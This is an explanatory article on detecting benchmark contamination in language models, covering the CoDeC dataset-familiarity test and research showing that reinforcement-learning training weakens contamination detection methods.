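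Variety within a benchmark creates the opposite risk, that a model scores high without having seen it. When Zawalski and colleagues combined four unrelated sources that each scored below 20%, the mixture scored between 37% and 57%, depending on the model. A dataset made of one repeated text scored 0% even if the model had trained on it, because the added item revealed the next one. The researchers suggest also testing an older model that can't have seen the benchmark, to measure the score the dataset produces without exposure. On the project page, they interpret absolute scores more cautiously than in the paper, treating anything from 40% to 80% as ambiguous.

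CoDeC also needs the probability of every token in a text. Anyone can obtain these from a model with downloadable weights, but many commercial services return only the model's output. The researchers suggest that an evaluator could estimate the probabilities from repeated outputs, though this would add noise. When the probabilities are available, the test takes little compute. A sample of 100 items gave stable scores in their experiments, and each item requires only two passes through the model for each choice of added text.

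### Lower probability and lower accuracy

DeepSeek warns that few-shot prompts lower R1's performance, which is different from the effect CoDeC measures. CoDeC measures the probability of words already in the benchmark, often just the question, while few-shot accuracy depends on the new text the model writes after the question and on whether a program can extract the answer.

Either measure can fall without the other. An unrelated example might make a question's wording slightly less probable while the model still solves it. Another might make the wording more probable, because the questions share a format, but lead the model to copy a short solution and make a mistake. R1-0528's losses on newly generated football matches, for instance, can't be a sign of memorisation.

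A reasoning model's CoDeC scores can also look ordinary. In Zawalski and colleagues' appendix, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 scored 26% on GSM8K's test set, which means that an added problem made the next question more probable about three-quarters of the time. A separate test of accuracy would be needed to show whether the added problem also helped the model solve that question.

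### Detection after reasoning training

Turning a model into a reasoning model can hide traces of contamination. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detection methods, not including CoDeC, on models they had contaminated themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of the questions from six benchmarks, including AIME and GPQA, with solutions from a stronger model. They then trained it further on questions from outside the benchmarks, using the kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1.

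Their AUC compares individual questions from the same benchmark, which is a stricter test than separating whole datasets. LiRA, the most successful method in the first stage, compares the suspect model's probabilities with those of a reference model.

| Stage of training | Loss | Min-K% | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on benchmark questions | 75.5% | 75.0% | 89.1% |
| After further reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 61.3% | 80.1% |

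The contaminated model kept much of its advantage. After reinforcement learning on clean questions, it averaged 45.6% on the six benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model trained in the same two stages without the benchmark questions. Longer reinforcement learning, of only 156 steps, made detection with loss and Min-K% nearly as inaccurate as guessing.

Wang and colleagues traced the effect mainly to clipping, the limit on probability changes that Shao and colleagues had also studied. Without clipping, the AUC for loss fell by only 2.2 points instead of 14.2. Additional fine-tuning on clean data didn't hide the contamination, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. They argue mathematically that clipping lets the model's confidence on unseen questions catch up with its confidence on seen ones, though the proof relies on a simplified model of training.

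Contamination was even harder to detect when it happened in the last stage of training. The researchers fine-tuned four reasoning models on benchmark questions with long chains of thought. The average score of the R1 model distilled into Llama 8B rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but no detection method averaged an AUC above 66% for any of the four models. The models had also become more confident on similar unseen questions, which left little difference between seen and unseen questions for the methods to detect.

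These results don't apply directly to CoDeC, because the ten methods looked for differences between seen and unseen questions, mostly in the models' own answers, while CoDeC measures familiarity with a whole dataset. If training on half of a benchmark makes the other half familiar, the CoDeC score might rise for both. But reinforcement learning could also change how a model responds to added text, as heavy tuning for chat and reasoning apparently did with GPT-OSS. Running CoDeC on Wang and colleagues' models before and after each training stage would test this directly. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers release more intermediate versions of their models, so that outsiders can look for contamination before later training hides it.
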